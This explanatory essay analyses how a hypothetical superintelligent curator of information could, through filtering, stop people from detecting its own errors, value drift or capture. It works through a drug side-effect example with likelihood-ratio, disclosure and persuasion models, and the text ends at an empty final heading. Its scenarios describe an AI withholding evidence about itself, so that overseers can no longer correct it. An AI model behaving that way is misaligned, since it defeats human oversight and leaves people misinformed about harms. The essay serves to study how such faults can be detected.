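# Losing the ability to detect a superintelligent curator's errors or corruption

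## What would a superintelligent curator do, and what could people lose?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. A curator is an agent that decides which information reaches a population, such as a state censor or, on a small scale, a school board that chooses textbooks. A superintelligent curator would decide what people may learn and would understand most subjects far better than any of them. No such system exists, so claims about one rest on philosophical argument, mathematical models, and experience with weaker filters, both human and artificial.

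A superintelligent curator might withhold true information without being hostile. Such information can mislead people who lack the background to weigh it, and a curator that foresees this may leave them with more accurate beliefs by keeping it from them. But people also need information about the curator itself. It may be wrong, its aims may have shifted, or someone may have taken control of it. Any evidence of this would have to pass through the curator's own filter, so people could lose the ability to detect these problems even if they lost little else.

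### Paternalism about belief

Ordinary paternalism limits people's choices for their own good without their consent, as a seat-belt law does. Epistemic paternalism aims to improve what people believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the debate about it with a 1991 paper on the control of communication. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defended the practice in the book *Epistemic Paternalism*, arguing that people overrate their own reasoning. We can see why others should take intellectual advice and use reasoning aids, but tend not to see why we should, so people will often decline such help when it is optional.

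Goldman's definition of epistemic paternalism is narrow. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, breaks it into three conditions: one party withholds evidence from another, does so without the other's consent, and does so to make the other more likely to believe truths or avoid errors. She points out that people can also steer someone's beliefs without withholding anything. A teacher can dwell on a theory's simplicity and never mention explanatory power, and a doctor can choose the order in which a patient hears about the treatments. The broader definition covers these cases too, because it counts interfering with people's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Ahlstrom-Vij's version uses "without consulting them", but Jackson prefers "without their consent" because someone who asks your opinion, hears you refuse and interferes anyway is surely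 still a paternalist.

The broader definition suits a superintelligence, which could steer people by what it emphasizes and how it orders information, as well as by leaving information out. But omission matters most for detecting faults, and Goldman's main example is an omission.

In criminal trials, judges commonly keep some relevant evidence from jurors, such as hearsay (a witness's account of what somebody else said out of court) and the defendant's past convictions. *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism* (Simpson, 2022) notes that jurors cannot choose to look at this material either. The purpose is accuracy, since the people who framed the rules expected such evidence to mislead a jury more than it would help. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes Goldman's comparison with parents who keep dangerous toys away from children.

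The jury case matters here mainly for who besides the jury knows what the withheld evidence was, though philosophers usually use it to discuss whether the judge may withhold the evidence at all. The judge who ruled on the evidence knows what it was, as do the lawyer who wanted to use it and the lawyer who objected. The appeal court can know too. Under Rule 103 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 103. Rulings on Evidence*), a party that wants to challenge an exclusion must tell the trial court what the evidence was, unless the context makes that plain. Lawyers call this an offer of proof, and in North Carolina they should make it while the jury is out of the room, according to the UNC School of Government's *Rulings on Evidence [Rule 103]*. The federal rule requires it because the judge needs to hear of a possible error and opposing counsel needs the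 chance to correct it, according to the drafting committee's notes, hosted by Justia.

Without that record, the appeal fails. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to find error for a litigant named Kelley because nobody had made an adequate offer of proof at trial. The judges may well have been able and willing to correct a bad ruling, but they had no adequate record to examine.

So others in the court know about the evidence kept from the jurors. The lawyer who offered it is an independent channel, meaning a source of information about the curator or the world whose content the curator does not control. Jurors also know that the rules exist. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a collection of essays by various philosophers, treat people who accept the role of juror as agreeing to some ignorance, which is hard to reconcile with the "without consent" condition.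 They contrast this with interference when people don't know that it exists, who designed it or what it is for. People who get their information through a superintelligent curator could be in that worse position, with nobody able to see what was withheld, as the lawyers and appeal judges can.

Simpson accepts the jury case but resists extending it to society at large. In his example, you overhear a stranger in a library who wants to read about the Vietnam War, and you hide the one unreliable book on the shelf. This may help her, but her interests will shift as she reads, and the bad book might have been a good way into a part of the subject you didn't know she would care about. A superintelligence could perhaps answer much of this objection, since it might predict each reader's interests better than the reader does. The courtroom worry is harder to answer that way, because it concerns what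 people can find out when they see only what the curator lets through, and a cleverer curator still doesn't give them an opposing lawyer.

### Mistake, value drift and capture

Suppose a drug helps most patients who take it and harms some. Doctors and patients write reports of the side effects. A curator reads the reports and expects that, if they circulate, many patients will overestimate the danger and give up a treatment that would have helped them. So it withholds the reports. Its filtering policy is the rule it uses to decide what to pass on and what to withhold.

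It is unclear whether this counts as epistemic paternalism, because the curator wants patients to be well as well as to have an accurate idea of whether the drug is worth taking. Jackson finds the same mixture of motives in the judge, who cares about the jury's beliefs largely because they determine whether an innocent person goes to prison. She argues that if only purely epistemic motives count, real cases become very rare and even the jury case doesn't qualify. As long as accurate beliefs and good health go together, the same policy serves both of the curator's motives. But if a false belief would keep more patients on a useful drug, a curator that cares more about health has a reason to leave that belief uncorrected.

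A curator can go wrong in three ways. A mistake is a false belief or bad judgment by a curator that still has its intended aims. It might blame patients' liver failures on the underlying disease and so judge the drug much safer than it is. Value drift is a change in the curator's aims away from the intended ones. A curator built to protect patients' health might come to aim at keeping as many patients as possible on treatment, which for years had amounted to nearly the same thing. Capture happens when a person or group controls the curator for their own ends. For example, the drug's manufacturer might take over the filter and use it to protect sales. "Corruption" covers value drift and capture, but not mistakes.

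Describing an AI's "beliefs" and "aims" in this way does not require a view about machine minds. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, leaves open whether AI systems have justified beliefs as humans do, and defines the systems by how they affect the flow of knowledge. In the sense that matters for patients, a curator "believes" that the drug is safe if it filters information as though the drug were safe.

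Critics of censorship have most often worried about capture. Simpson warns that once someone has built an apparatus for controlling information, people with bad purposes will seek control of it, however good its builders' purposes were. How easily anyone could seize a superintelligence is a separate question. If the system were well defended, capture might be less of a concern than it is with a ministry, and the concern would shift to mistakes and drift, which can happen without an intruder.

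These cases look the same to patients. They see no reports whether the curator has misjudged the drug, has come to care about the wrong thing, is controlled by the manufacturer, or is right.

### From a fault to its repair

Repairing a fault takes four steps, each of which depends on the one before. First, the fault must leave a trace, an observable effect from which someone could infer it. In the drug case, the traces are the damaged livers and the reports about them. Second, the trace must reach someone. Third, that person must recognise it as a sign of a fault. Fourth, someone must be able to act by overruling the curator, changing it or switching it off. Detection means coming to have good reason to believe that the curator has a fault, and it is complete at the third step. Correction means repairing the fault, and it can fail even after detection, because people may know that a curator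 is faulty and have no power over it.

Write $p_1$ for the chance that the fault leaves a trace, $p_2$ for the chance that an existing trace reaches someone, $p_3$ for the chance that whoever receives it recognises it, and $p_4$ for the chance that recognition leads to repair. The chance of correction along this route is then

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4.$$

With every factor at 0.9, the product is about 0.66. If a filter lowers $p_2$ to 0.01 and the other factors stay at 0.9, the product falls to about 0.007. These figures are illustrative, but the product can never exceed its smallest factor, whatever the values. Better-trained doctors and a stronger regulator raise $p_3$ and $p_4$, but this helps little if the reports never arrive.

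A serious fault leaves many traces, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them to hide it. How much this helps people detect the fault depends on whether the traces get through independently. If each of a hundred reports of liver damage has a one per cent chance of slipping past the filter, and those chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. If the curator consistently applies a single rule to all the reports, they pass or fail together and the probability stays at one per cent. Human censors tire and disagree with one another, which makes their decisions more independent. A single superintelligence applying one policy everywhere would plausibly be closer to the second case, though that is extrapolation, since nobody has observed one.

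Filtering keeps traces from people who might otherwise see them, and it may also make people less able to recognize the traces they do see. A doctor treating a liver patient has a trace that no filter stopped. But how much she can infer from a single case depends on what else she knows. If she has never read of another case, she will reasonably suspect alcohol or a virus before the drug, and she is even less likely to suspect the curator. If she had read the withheld reports, she could have seen that her patient looked like part of a pattern.

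The same reports are evidence about whether the drug is safe and about whether the curator has judged its safety well. A curator that considers only whether patients will misread them as evidence about the drug overlooks their use in checking its own judgment. Even with no wish to protect itself, it can take away people's means to check it while trying to spare them a needless scare.

### Control that nobody has used

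Harris, in *Epistemic Domination*, defines epistemic domination as the nonmutual capacity of one party to control the evidence available to another. Because it is a capacity, a curator can have it without ever withholding anything. It also implies no ill will. Parents dominate young children in this sense, usually to the children's benefit. Epistemic domination comes in degrees. A teacher has it over a pupil for fewer hours and on fewer subjects than a parent does.

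Much of the argument depends on the word "nonmutual". Harris argues that when two people each control a good part of what the other learns, both have a reason to cooperate. Neither can easily manipulate the other, because the would-be manipulator gets some of their own information from the intended victim. A curator would also get some of its evidence from the people it serves, such as side-effect reports written by patients and doctors, but that need not make the control mutual. A parent learns things from a child too, but they are a small part of what the parent knows, and the parent can usually tell when the child has got something wrong. A superintelligence with its own instruments and better judgment would be in much the same position with adults.

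Harris thinks harm can occur without bad intent. A misinformed parent may keep good evidence from a child with the best intentions, perhaps because someone else controls what the parent sees, and error can spread down several levels in this way. He also thinks that people can be harmed just by realising that someone else controls their evidence, because they may no longer know whom to trust, even if the party in control is honest and well informed. In the drug case, patients would still have a problem if the curator passed on every report but could have stopped the reports unseen. A month without reports might mean a month without side effects, but patients could conclude this only by trusting that the curator had withheld nothing.

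People can often escape existing forms of epistemic domination. In *On Epistemic Domination*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Harris observes that people under online censorship often get round it with virtual private networks, and that heavy-handed control is obvious enough to make them look for what is missing. He adds that prominent media figures have only a weak hold on audiences who can easily turn to someone else.

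Today's AI assistants are closer to the media figures than to the imagined curator. Marchal and colleagues observe that language models already curate the information people receive, often in place of a web search. They expect that later systems, if deeply built into digital infrastructure, could reorganise whole stores of knowledge and affect what stays accessible. For now, a patient who doubts what an assistant tells her about a drug can ask a pharmacist or another company's model.

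## How does filtering information hide the filter's own faults?

A trace can reveal a fault only if people are more likely to see it when the curator has the fault than when it doesn't. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{what people see}\mid\text{the curator has the fault})}{P(\text{what people see}\mid\text{it does not})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 50 means that the evidence is fifty times as probable if the fault exists as if it doesn't. With a ratio of 1, the evidence doesn't help determine whether the fault exists. This follows from the "law of likelihood", as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. Under this law, evidence supports one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable on that hypothesis, and the ratio measures how strongly. Classical statisticians in the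 tradition of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson reject the law, but their significance tests wouldn't help with a ratio of 1 either, because a test on data that look the same with or without a fault indicates a fault equally often in both cases.

So a filter can hide a fault by bringing the ratio close to 1, even if some reports still get through.

### Counting the reports

Suppose the curator has judged the drug safe, so that "the drug is harmful" and "the curator is wrong about the drug" amount to the same hypothesis. A safe drug yields 10 side-effect reports a year on average, since some patients fall ill by coincidence, and a harmful one yields 30. If the reports arise independently, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly $n$ reports is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n/n!$ for an average of $\lambda$. The ratio for $n$ unfiltered reports is then

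$$\frac{e^{-30}\,30^n}{e^{-10}\,10^n}=3^n e^{-20}.$$

For 30 reports this comes to about 424,000 to 1 in favour of "harmful".

Now suppose a filter passes a random third of all reports, whether or not the drug is harmful, and people know this. Filtered Poisson counts are also Poisson, with the true average multiplied by the pass rate, as Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*. People should expect about 3.3 reports from a safe drug and 10 from a harmful one. If 10 arrive, the ratio is $3^{10}e^{-20/3}$, or about 75 to 1. This evidence is much weaker, but it accumulates. Three such years give the same 424,000 to 1 as one unfiltered year, so random filtering at a known rate only slows detection.

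The delay can still matter. If people start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the curator having misjudged the drug, a ratio of 75 leaves them at about 13 to 1 against. The full ratio of 424,000 would take them to about 424 to 1 in favour.

If the filter instead passes every report when the drug is safe but only a third when it is harmful, people see about 10 reports a year either way. Any given count is then as probable with a harmful drug as with a safe one, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many reports arrive, even over a century. Filtering that depends on the fault in this way makes the fault impossible to detect from the reports.

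An unknown pass rate causes a different problem. Brennan and colleagues point out that many events with few reported look the same as few events with most reported, and that "everything was reported" always fits the counts unless someone adds outside information. Suppose people think the filter is equally likely to pass every report or a third of them, regardless of the drug. They would learn almost nothing from ten reports (the ratio is about 0.99), because a harmful drug behind a strict filter and a safe drug behind an open one both produce ten. But 30 reports would be nearly conclusive evidence of harm, and 3 would favour safety by about 30 to 1. People could learn the pass rate from other drugs and apply it to this one, but if the filtering is fault-dependent, that check would mislead them. They would examine drugs that are safe, find that the curator passes every report, and conclude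 that it had passed every report about this one.

More data of the same kind cannot separate the cause from the filter. Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026) met the same difficulty in *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, which studies how new words spread using counts from press archives. The expected count depends on the share of people who use a word, multiplied by how often they use it and by the chance that the archive records it. It is therefore the same whether a fifth of speakers use the word at a given rate or a tenth use it twice as often. Area and colleagues call this structural non-identifiability, which no amount of data removes, as opposed to practical non-identifiability, where there is too little data. Adding channels doesn't by itself separate the share of users from how often they use the word. By the same reasoning, a second news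 service behind the same curator would give people more text without resolving the ambiguity.

Filtered reports can sometimes reveal how much the filter removed. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, show that a constant, unknown pass rate can be recovered from the reported series when cases cause further cases, as in an epidemic, because random omissions weaken the link between one week's count and the next. This works in their simplest model, but they note that some modest extensions of it destroy the result. It also wouldn't work for side effects, which aren't contagious. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) instead uses repeated reports of the same incident from city residents. The first report establishes that the incident exists, and the later ones show how readily people report. This method would fail if a curator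 withheld every report about a given patient.

Even without a censor, drug safety monitoring misses an unknown share of side effects, because doctors and patients often don't report them. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites under-reporting as high as 94 per cent, while *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* found no current estimate for that country. The share that gets reported can also change. Reports of hair loss from the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide jumped around the time the US drug regulator flagged the problem, and *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* could not rule out that media attention was responsible.

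In practice, a measurement from another source helps. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, estimated under-reporting for two eye medicines by comparing spontaneous reports with a separate study that actively looked for reactions. Without such a measurement, estimates can be badly wrong. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) gives a case in which standard vague assumptions about both the number of events and the reporting rate lead to an infinite estimate of the true number.

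### The mistake that protects itself

Even an honest curator could accidentally lower its pass rate by nearly the amount needed to hide a drug's harm. Suppose it wrongly believes that the drug is safe. It expects about 10 coincidental reports a year, but 30 arrive. It attributes the surplus to rumour, or to patients blaming the drug for their disease, so it classes about 20 of the reports as misinformation and withholds them. Doctors read the remaining 10, find nothing odd and go on prescribing, and nobody proposes a study or writes in to object. If the drug were safe, there would have been no surplus, and the curator would have passed all the reports.

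A superintelligence would presumably treat 30 reports as some reason to reconsider before discarding any. The mistake would survive only if the curator had other support for it, such as a wrong account of how the disease itself damages the liver. Some mistakes would be caught at once, and those that lasted would fit well with the curator's other beliefs.

The lack of objections could then strengthen the mistake. To the curator, a removed claim that nobody missed looks like one that deserved removal, even though removing it took away what people would have needed to object. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a decision rule can entrench itself in much this way. Their example can be put in terms of lending. Nine in ten applicants belong to one type and one in ten to another, and all of them would repay. The lender's rule has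 one adjustable number, from zero to some maximum, that sets how strongly it favours the rarer type. At any setting above zero, only the rarer type gets loans. The lender then retrains the rule on the loans it has made. Because all the borrowers were of the rarer type and repaid, retraining pushes the number to its maximum. If the lender had seen what all the applicants would have done, retraining would have set the number to zero and everyone would have got a loan.

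The population in this example never changes, so the whole error comes from outcomes the lender never observes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media content moderation among the areas where it arises. The analogy with a curator is imperfect, because a curator reads what it withholds, whereas the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But the curator doesn't see how other people would have tested the withheld claim, argued over it and perhaps found the liver damage in their own patients.

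Missing outcomes don't always prevent learning. In a problem called apple tasting, a buyer learns whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses a buyer who can also choose which apple to consider next. For a broad class of problems, the number of mistakes grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of apples, so the error rate falls towards zero. Where the possible patterns of good and bad apples are too varied, mistakes stay proportional to the number of apples whatever the buyer does. To learn, the buyer has to eat some doubtful apples. A curator that released only what it already believed to be true would never test doubtful claims, so it couldn't use their outcomes to correct its judgement.

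People outside the curator also have trouble checking its removals. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about using AI against misinformation, describes the problem as a circle that traps the engineers who build such systems. To know that the removed items were false, they must know that the selection process was reliable, but to know that, they must already know that the items were false. To escape the circle, they need independent evidence about either the items or the process. In the drug case, someone could examine the patients behind the 20 withheld reports, or test the curator on questions with independently established answers.

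Engineers do test samples of automated decisions, but *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that they can feasibly test only a very small share. A small share may be enough to estimate overall accuracy, since a random sample of 400 removals gives an estimate to within about five percentage points. It is much worse for finding a particular mistake. If reports about our drug make up one removal in 10,000, a sample of 400 has about a 4 per cent chance of including even one. The testers also need their own way of telling whether a sampled report was false. If they look it up in sources that the curator has filtered, they are relying on the curator to check its own decisions.

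The same paper observes that censored information often has sincere and intelligent defenders, whose objections can expose a wrong removal. Plenty of false claims have sincere defenders too, so the fact that a removed claim has defenders is only weak evidence about whether it is true. The defenders' arguments and data could be much stronger evidence, but the filter withholds them.

Unfiltered debate is not reliable either. The paper grants that expert consensus changes over time and that a majority can argue its way into an error and believe that free speech has worked. It favours many human intermediaries, such as journalists and civil society groups, who contest one another's claims. Harris similarly argues in a book on misinformation that some content moderation can worsen the threats to knowledge it is meant to address. One advantage of open debate is that a claim that loses the argument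 usually stays in circulation, so someone can pick it up again when new cases appear.

### Traces that no filter touches

People experience some effects of a fault directly. A patient feels pain, a family without food knows it is hungry, and people who live beside a collapsed bridge can see that it fell. A curator of information can't withhold these effects, though it can influence how people interpret them. People can learn about other effects only through records, because nobody directly perceives a death rate, a trend over forty years or a famine on another continent.

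A single doctor can miss even a common harm. Suppose the drug raises a patient's yearly chance of a heart attack from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug would see an average of 2.4 heart attacks a year instead of 2, and after twenty years of careful counting, her records would typically favour a raised risk by a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1. In a national register of a million patients on the drug, the same effect would show up as 2,000 extra heart attacks in one year, about twenty times the ordinary chance variation. Whoever controls the register therefore controls nearly all the evidence that the drug does harm, even though each of those patients felt the heart attack.

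*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) pools individual reports of harm, for instance from vaccines or mortgage decisions, to find groups that are harmed disproportionately. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. If the first is 1.75 times the second, and the group's members are at most 1.25 times as likely as people in general to report a harm when it happens, the group's true risk must be at least 1.4 times the average. This inference depends on the 1.25 limit, which can't be confirmed from the reports themselves. If a curator passed on one group's complaints more readily than another's, the inference would no longer be valid.

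Records of what would have happened otherwise are even harder to get, because sometimes they don't exist. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of earlier treatment decisions. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. A curator that kept a treatment from becoming known would create the same gap on a larger scale. Patients who were never offered the treatment wouldn't know they had missed it, and no results would exist for anyone to leak.

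Direct experience of a fault also informs other people only if someone reports it. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening skin reaction, and *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years. The patients and their doctors certainly knew that something was wrong, yet the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of the episodes.

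How much of this helps depends on the kind of fault. People tend to discover a mistake quickly when it concerns something they try for themselves, such as the strength of a bridge. Without records, they may never discover a mistake about a small change in risk. But an honestly mistaken curator doesn't know which evidence would expose its mistake. If it blames the disease for the liver failures, it has no reason to withhold statistics on liver failure, and a researcher could notice that cases rise wherever doctors prescribe the drug.

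Value drift may leave no trace for years, even without a filter. As long as keeping patients healthy and keeping them on treatment call for the same decisions, no one can tell from the curator's conduct which aim it has. Once the aims diverge, the traces are mostly in records. A patient who stays on a drug that has stopped helping may feel about the same as he would without it, and only a comparison with similar patients who stopped taking it would show that it no longer helps. To see that the curator had changed, someone would also need a record of its earlier decisions, and the curator might hold the only one.

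Capture seems more likely than an honest mistake to leave direct traces, because the captor wants something. If the captor is the drug's manufacturer, rival medicines may become scarce and prices may rise, which patients will notice at the pharmacy. The people who carried out the takeover also know about it. But shortages and high prices have many innocent causes, and the accomplices' testimony would still have to get through the filter. A captor can also suppress evidence that might lead to detection, including the liver statistics that an honestly mistaken curator would have let through.

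### Partial loss

The drug example also shows how gradually detection can fail. Suppose that every report about a safe drug passes the filter, giving 10 a year, and that a smaller share passes when the drug is harmful, giving an average of $m$ a year. If people know how the filter behaves, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by an average of $m\ln(m/10)-(m-10)$ a year when the drug is harmful. This rate determines how long they would typically need to reach 75 to 1.

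| Share that passes if the drug is harmful | Reports seen per year | Typical time to reach 75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 4 months |
| Two thirds | 20 | 13 months |
| Half | 15 | 4 years |
| 40 per cent | 12 | 23 years |
| 35 per cent | 10.5 | about 350 years |
| One third | 10 | never |

Withholding half the reports delays detection by a few years. Most of the damage comes as the number of reports let through nears what a safe drug would produce. A filter that withheld too many, letting through only five or six a year, would become detectable again, at least to people who knew its policy and could draw conclusions from how few reports arrived.

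The table assumes the reports are all people have. Suppose instead one region, with a tenth of the patients, keeps its own count, which the curator can't alter. Its doctors would expect 1 report a year from a safe drug and 3 from a harmful one. They would typically reach 75 to 1 in about three years and four months, even if the curator withheld exactly two thirds of the reports everywhere else.

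## Can people allow for a filter they know about?

Even without a count that the curator can't alter, people may be able to allow for the filter if they know roughly how it works. They can take two facts from each report, that something happened and that the curator chose to pass it on.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times out of your sight and tells you, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so taken at face value, three heads make the odds 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. This is right if the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed. But if the speaker reports every head and never mentions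 a tail, the other seven flips must have been tails. In a follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Zack Davis works out that the odds are then 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

A third speaker might want you to believe the coin favours heads, and so name three heads whenever there are at least three. This happens 99.7 per cent of the time if the coin favours heads and about 70 per cent of the time if it favours tails, so the same report from this speaker supports heads by only about 1.4 to 1.

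So people have to know the speaker's policy. A listener who reasons correctly and knows the policy is never misled by the selection, but Davis points out that one who is wrong about the policy can be badly misled. If a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time and someone flips it ten thousand times, there will be about a hundred tails. A speaker you wrongly believe to be impartial could truthfully report only those hundred flips and convince you that the coin nearly always lands tails.

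People also need to know how much the speaker had to choose from. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes, includes a toy calculation about someone who presents their four best arguments for a claim. Arguments vary in quality, and are slightly better on average if the claim is true. Four fairly good arguments favour the claim by about 2.3 to 1 if they were picked at random, but by only 1.3 to 1 if they are the best of six. If they are the best of ten, they count against the claim by 2.5 to 1, because the best four of ten should be better than that if the claim is true. A curator with access to most of the world's records could have thousands of arguments to choose from, and people would have little idea how many.

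Comparing speakers can help people allow for a filter. If only a few people select unfairly, their reports will differ from everyone else's and listeners can discount them. In another of Davis's models, a community punishes anyone who mentions too many unwelcome facts, so each member mentions only one. Different members choose different facts, so each fact is mentioned by someone. On a measure of decision quality that Davis admits is made up, this recovers about three quarters of what the community would lose if nobody mentioned any unwelcome facts. With a single curator, the same facts would be missing everywhere, and people would have no differently filtered account to compare with the curator's.

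Davis's remedy is for speakers to announce what they leave out. One reader replied that these announcements go out of date, since nobody can list in advance the topics that will become sensitive in a few years. A faulty curator could also publish the same description of its policy that a sound curator would.

### Calibrated but uninformed

People who know the curator's policy exactly can avoid false confidence, but the curator can still influence what they do by choosing what they find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully.

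The best investigation for the prosecutor gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. When the judge hears "guilty", she therefore puts the chance of guilt at exactly half, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get this result.

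The judge is calibrated, meaning that things she considers 50 per cent likely turn out to be true half the time, but she has learned less than she would have from a fairer investigation. Emmons and colleagues found something similar for AI assistants, where a person who knows the assistant's policy stays calibrated but becomes less certain. Calibration is a real protection, but people can stay perfectly calibrated and never find the fault if the filter keeps the likelihood ratio at 1.

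### When silence counts as bad news

People can sometimes work out from a speaker's silence what the speaker has withheld. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing.

If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, so buyers learn the true number, a result economists call unravelling.

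In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

If this carried over to a curator, people would assume the worst about the drug when the curator refused to release the statistics on liver failure. A curator whose statistics were merely disappointing would then prefer to release them. People wouldn't need past experience with the curator, which helps because nobody has ever dealt with a superintelligent one. Grossman's buyers have never dealt with the seller and draw their conclusions from the seller's motives alone.

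But the argument has demanding conditions:

- The speaker can't lie, because others can check its statements at almost no cost.
- Disclosing the evidence costs almost nothing, and the audience can take it all in.
- The speaker has the evidence, and the audience knows this.
- The audience knows which way the speaker wants its beliefs to move.
- The audience draws the sceptical conclusion from silence, which people in laboratory tests often do too weakly.

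The second condition would be hard to meet with a superintelligence. Grossman notes that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training before he could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The evidence that a superintelligence has misjudged a drug could be much harder to explain. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. The buyer still isn't fooled on average, but no longer learns everything.

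The third condition fails when the curator is honestly mistaken. Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, but a mistaken curator doesn't know which evidence counts against it, so its silence may be the same as if it were right. The unravelling argument applies better to capture, where the captor usually knows what happened.

Value drift and capture make the fourth condition doubtful. A buyer knows that a salesman wants a sale, but people who don't know the curator's current goals don't know which omissions to worry about. A curator controlled by the drug's manufacturer would hide the drug's harms, while one controlled by a rival would hide its benefits.

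Milgrom also assumes the buyer can detect any withholding, and acknowledges that this amounts to letting the buyer verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". But a curator that passes on ten reports and withholds twenty doesn't appear to be withholding anything.

### Innocent silence

Silence is also less informative when some speakers have innocent reasons for it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers would withhold information that affects their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In one of his models, as presented in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is uninformed or hiding bad news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and get a higher share price than the news justifies.

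Smith illustrates ordinary unravelling with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If every student has a transcript, they all show it. Now suppose one student in ten has no transcript and can't prove they lack one. Under Dye's model, everyone with an average below about 2.48 stays silent, which is nearly a quarter of the students who have transcripts. If half of all students lack a transcript, the cut-off rises to about 2.83, and 41 per cent of those who have one hide it.

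This harms students who aren't hiding anything. Students without transcripts average 3.0, but employers treat them as if they averaged 2.48 or 2.83, because they can't tell them apart from students who are hiding something.

Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than the model predicts, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. A curator might have similar reasons for admitting faults. But it would also have many innocent reasons for silence that a manager doesn't have, since its job is to withhold information for people's protection.

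An invented example shows how much this matters. It takes Dye's idea but not his model, and the numbers aren't estimates for any real system. Suppose people think there is a 5 per cent chance that the curator has a fault. They ask for the liver statistics, and a faulty curator would certainly refuse. Let $w$ be the chance that a sound curator would also refuse, because it expects people to misread the statistics. If the curator refuses, the probability that it has a fault is

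$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95w}.$$

| How often a sound curator would refuse | Chance of a fault, given a refusal |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 1 time in 100 | 84% |
| 1 time in 10 | 34% |
| Half the time | 9.5% |
| Always | 5% |

If a sound curator would rarely refuse, a refusal is a serious warning. If it would refuse half the time, a refusal raises the chance of a fault only from 5 to 9.5 per cent, and people would reasonably accept that it was probably protecting them. If it would always refuse, they learn nothing from a refusal. The more freedom the curator has to refuse for people's protection, the less they can learn when it does, even if it uses that freedom only as intended.

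People would also have to estimate $w$. They could look at how often the curator had refused similar requests, but they would need to know which of those refusals it made while it was sound. If it had been faulty for years, its record would make refusals look normal. They might instead ask the curator how often protection requires silence, but then it would supply the number they use to judge it.

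Schaefer (2022) adds occasional leaks to a model like Dye's and finds that they help, since managers have more trouble hiding information when leaks are more likely. But a higher chance of leaks also makes investors think better of a silent firm when nothing has leaked, which gives managers with bad news a stronger reason to withhold it.

The same thing happens in the curator example. Suppose a sound curator would refuse half the time, and half of all faults leak. People find out about half the faults, which is a large improvement. But when the curator refuses and nothing leaks, the chance of a fault is back at 5 per cent, because the lack of a leak cancels the suspicion that the refusal created, so the remaining faults are harder to suspect than they were without leaks.

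### What a listener can compute

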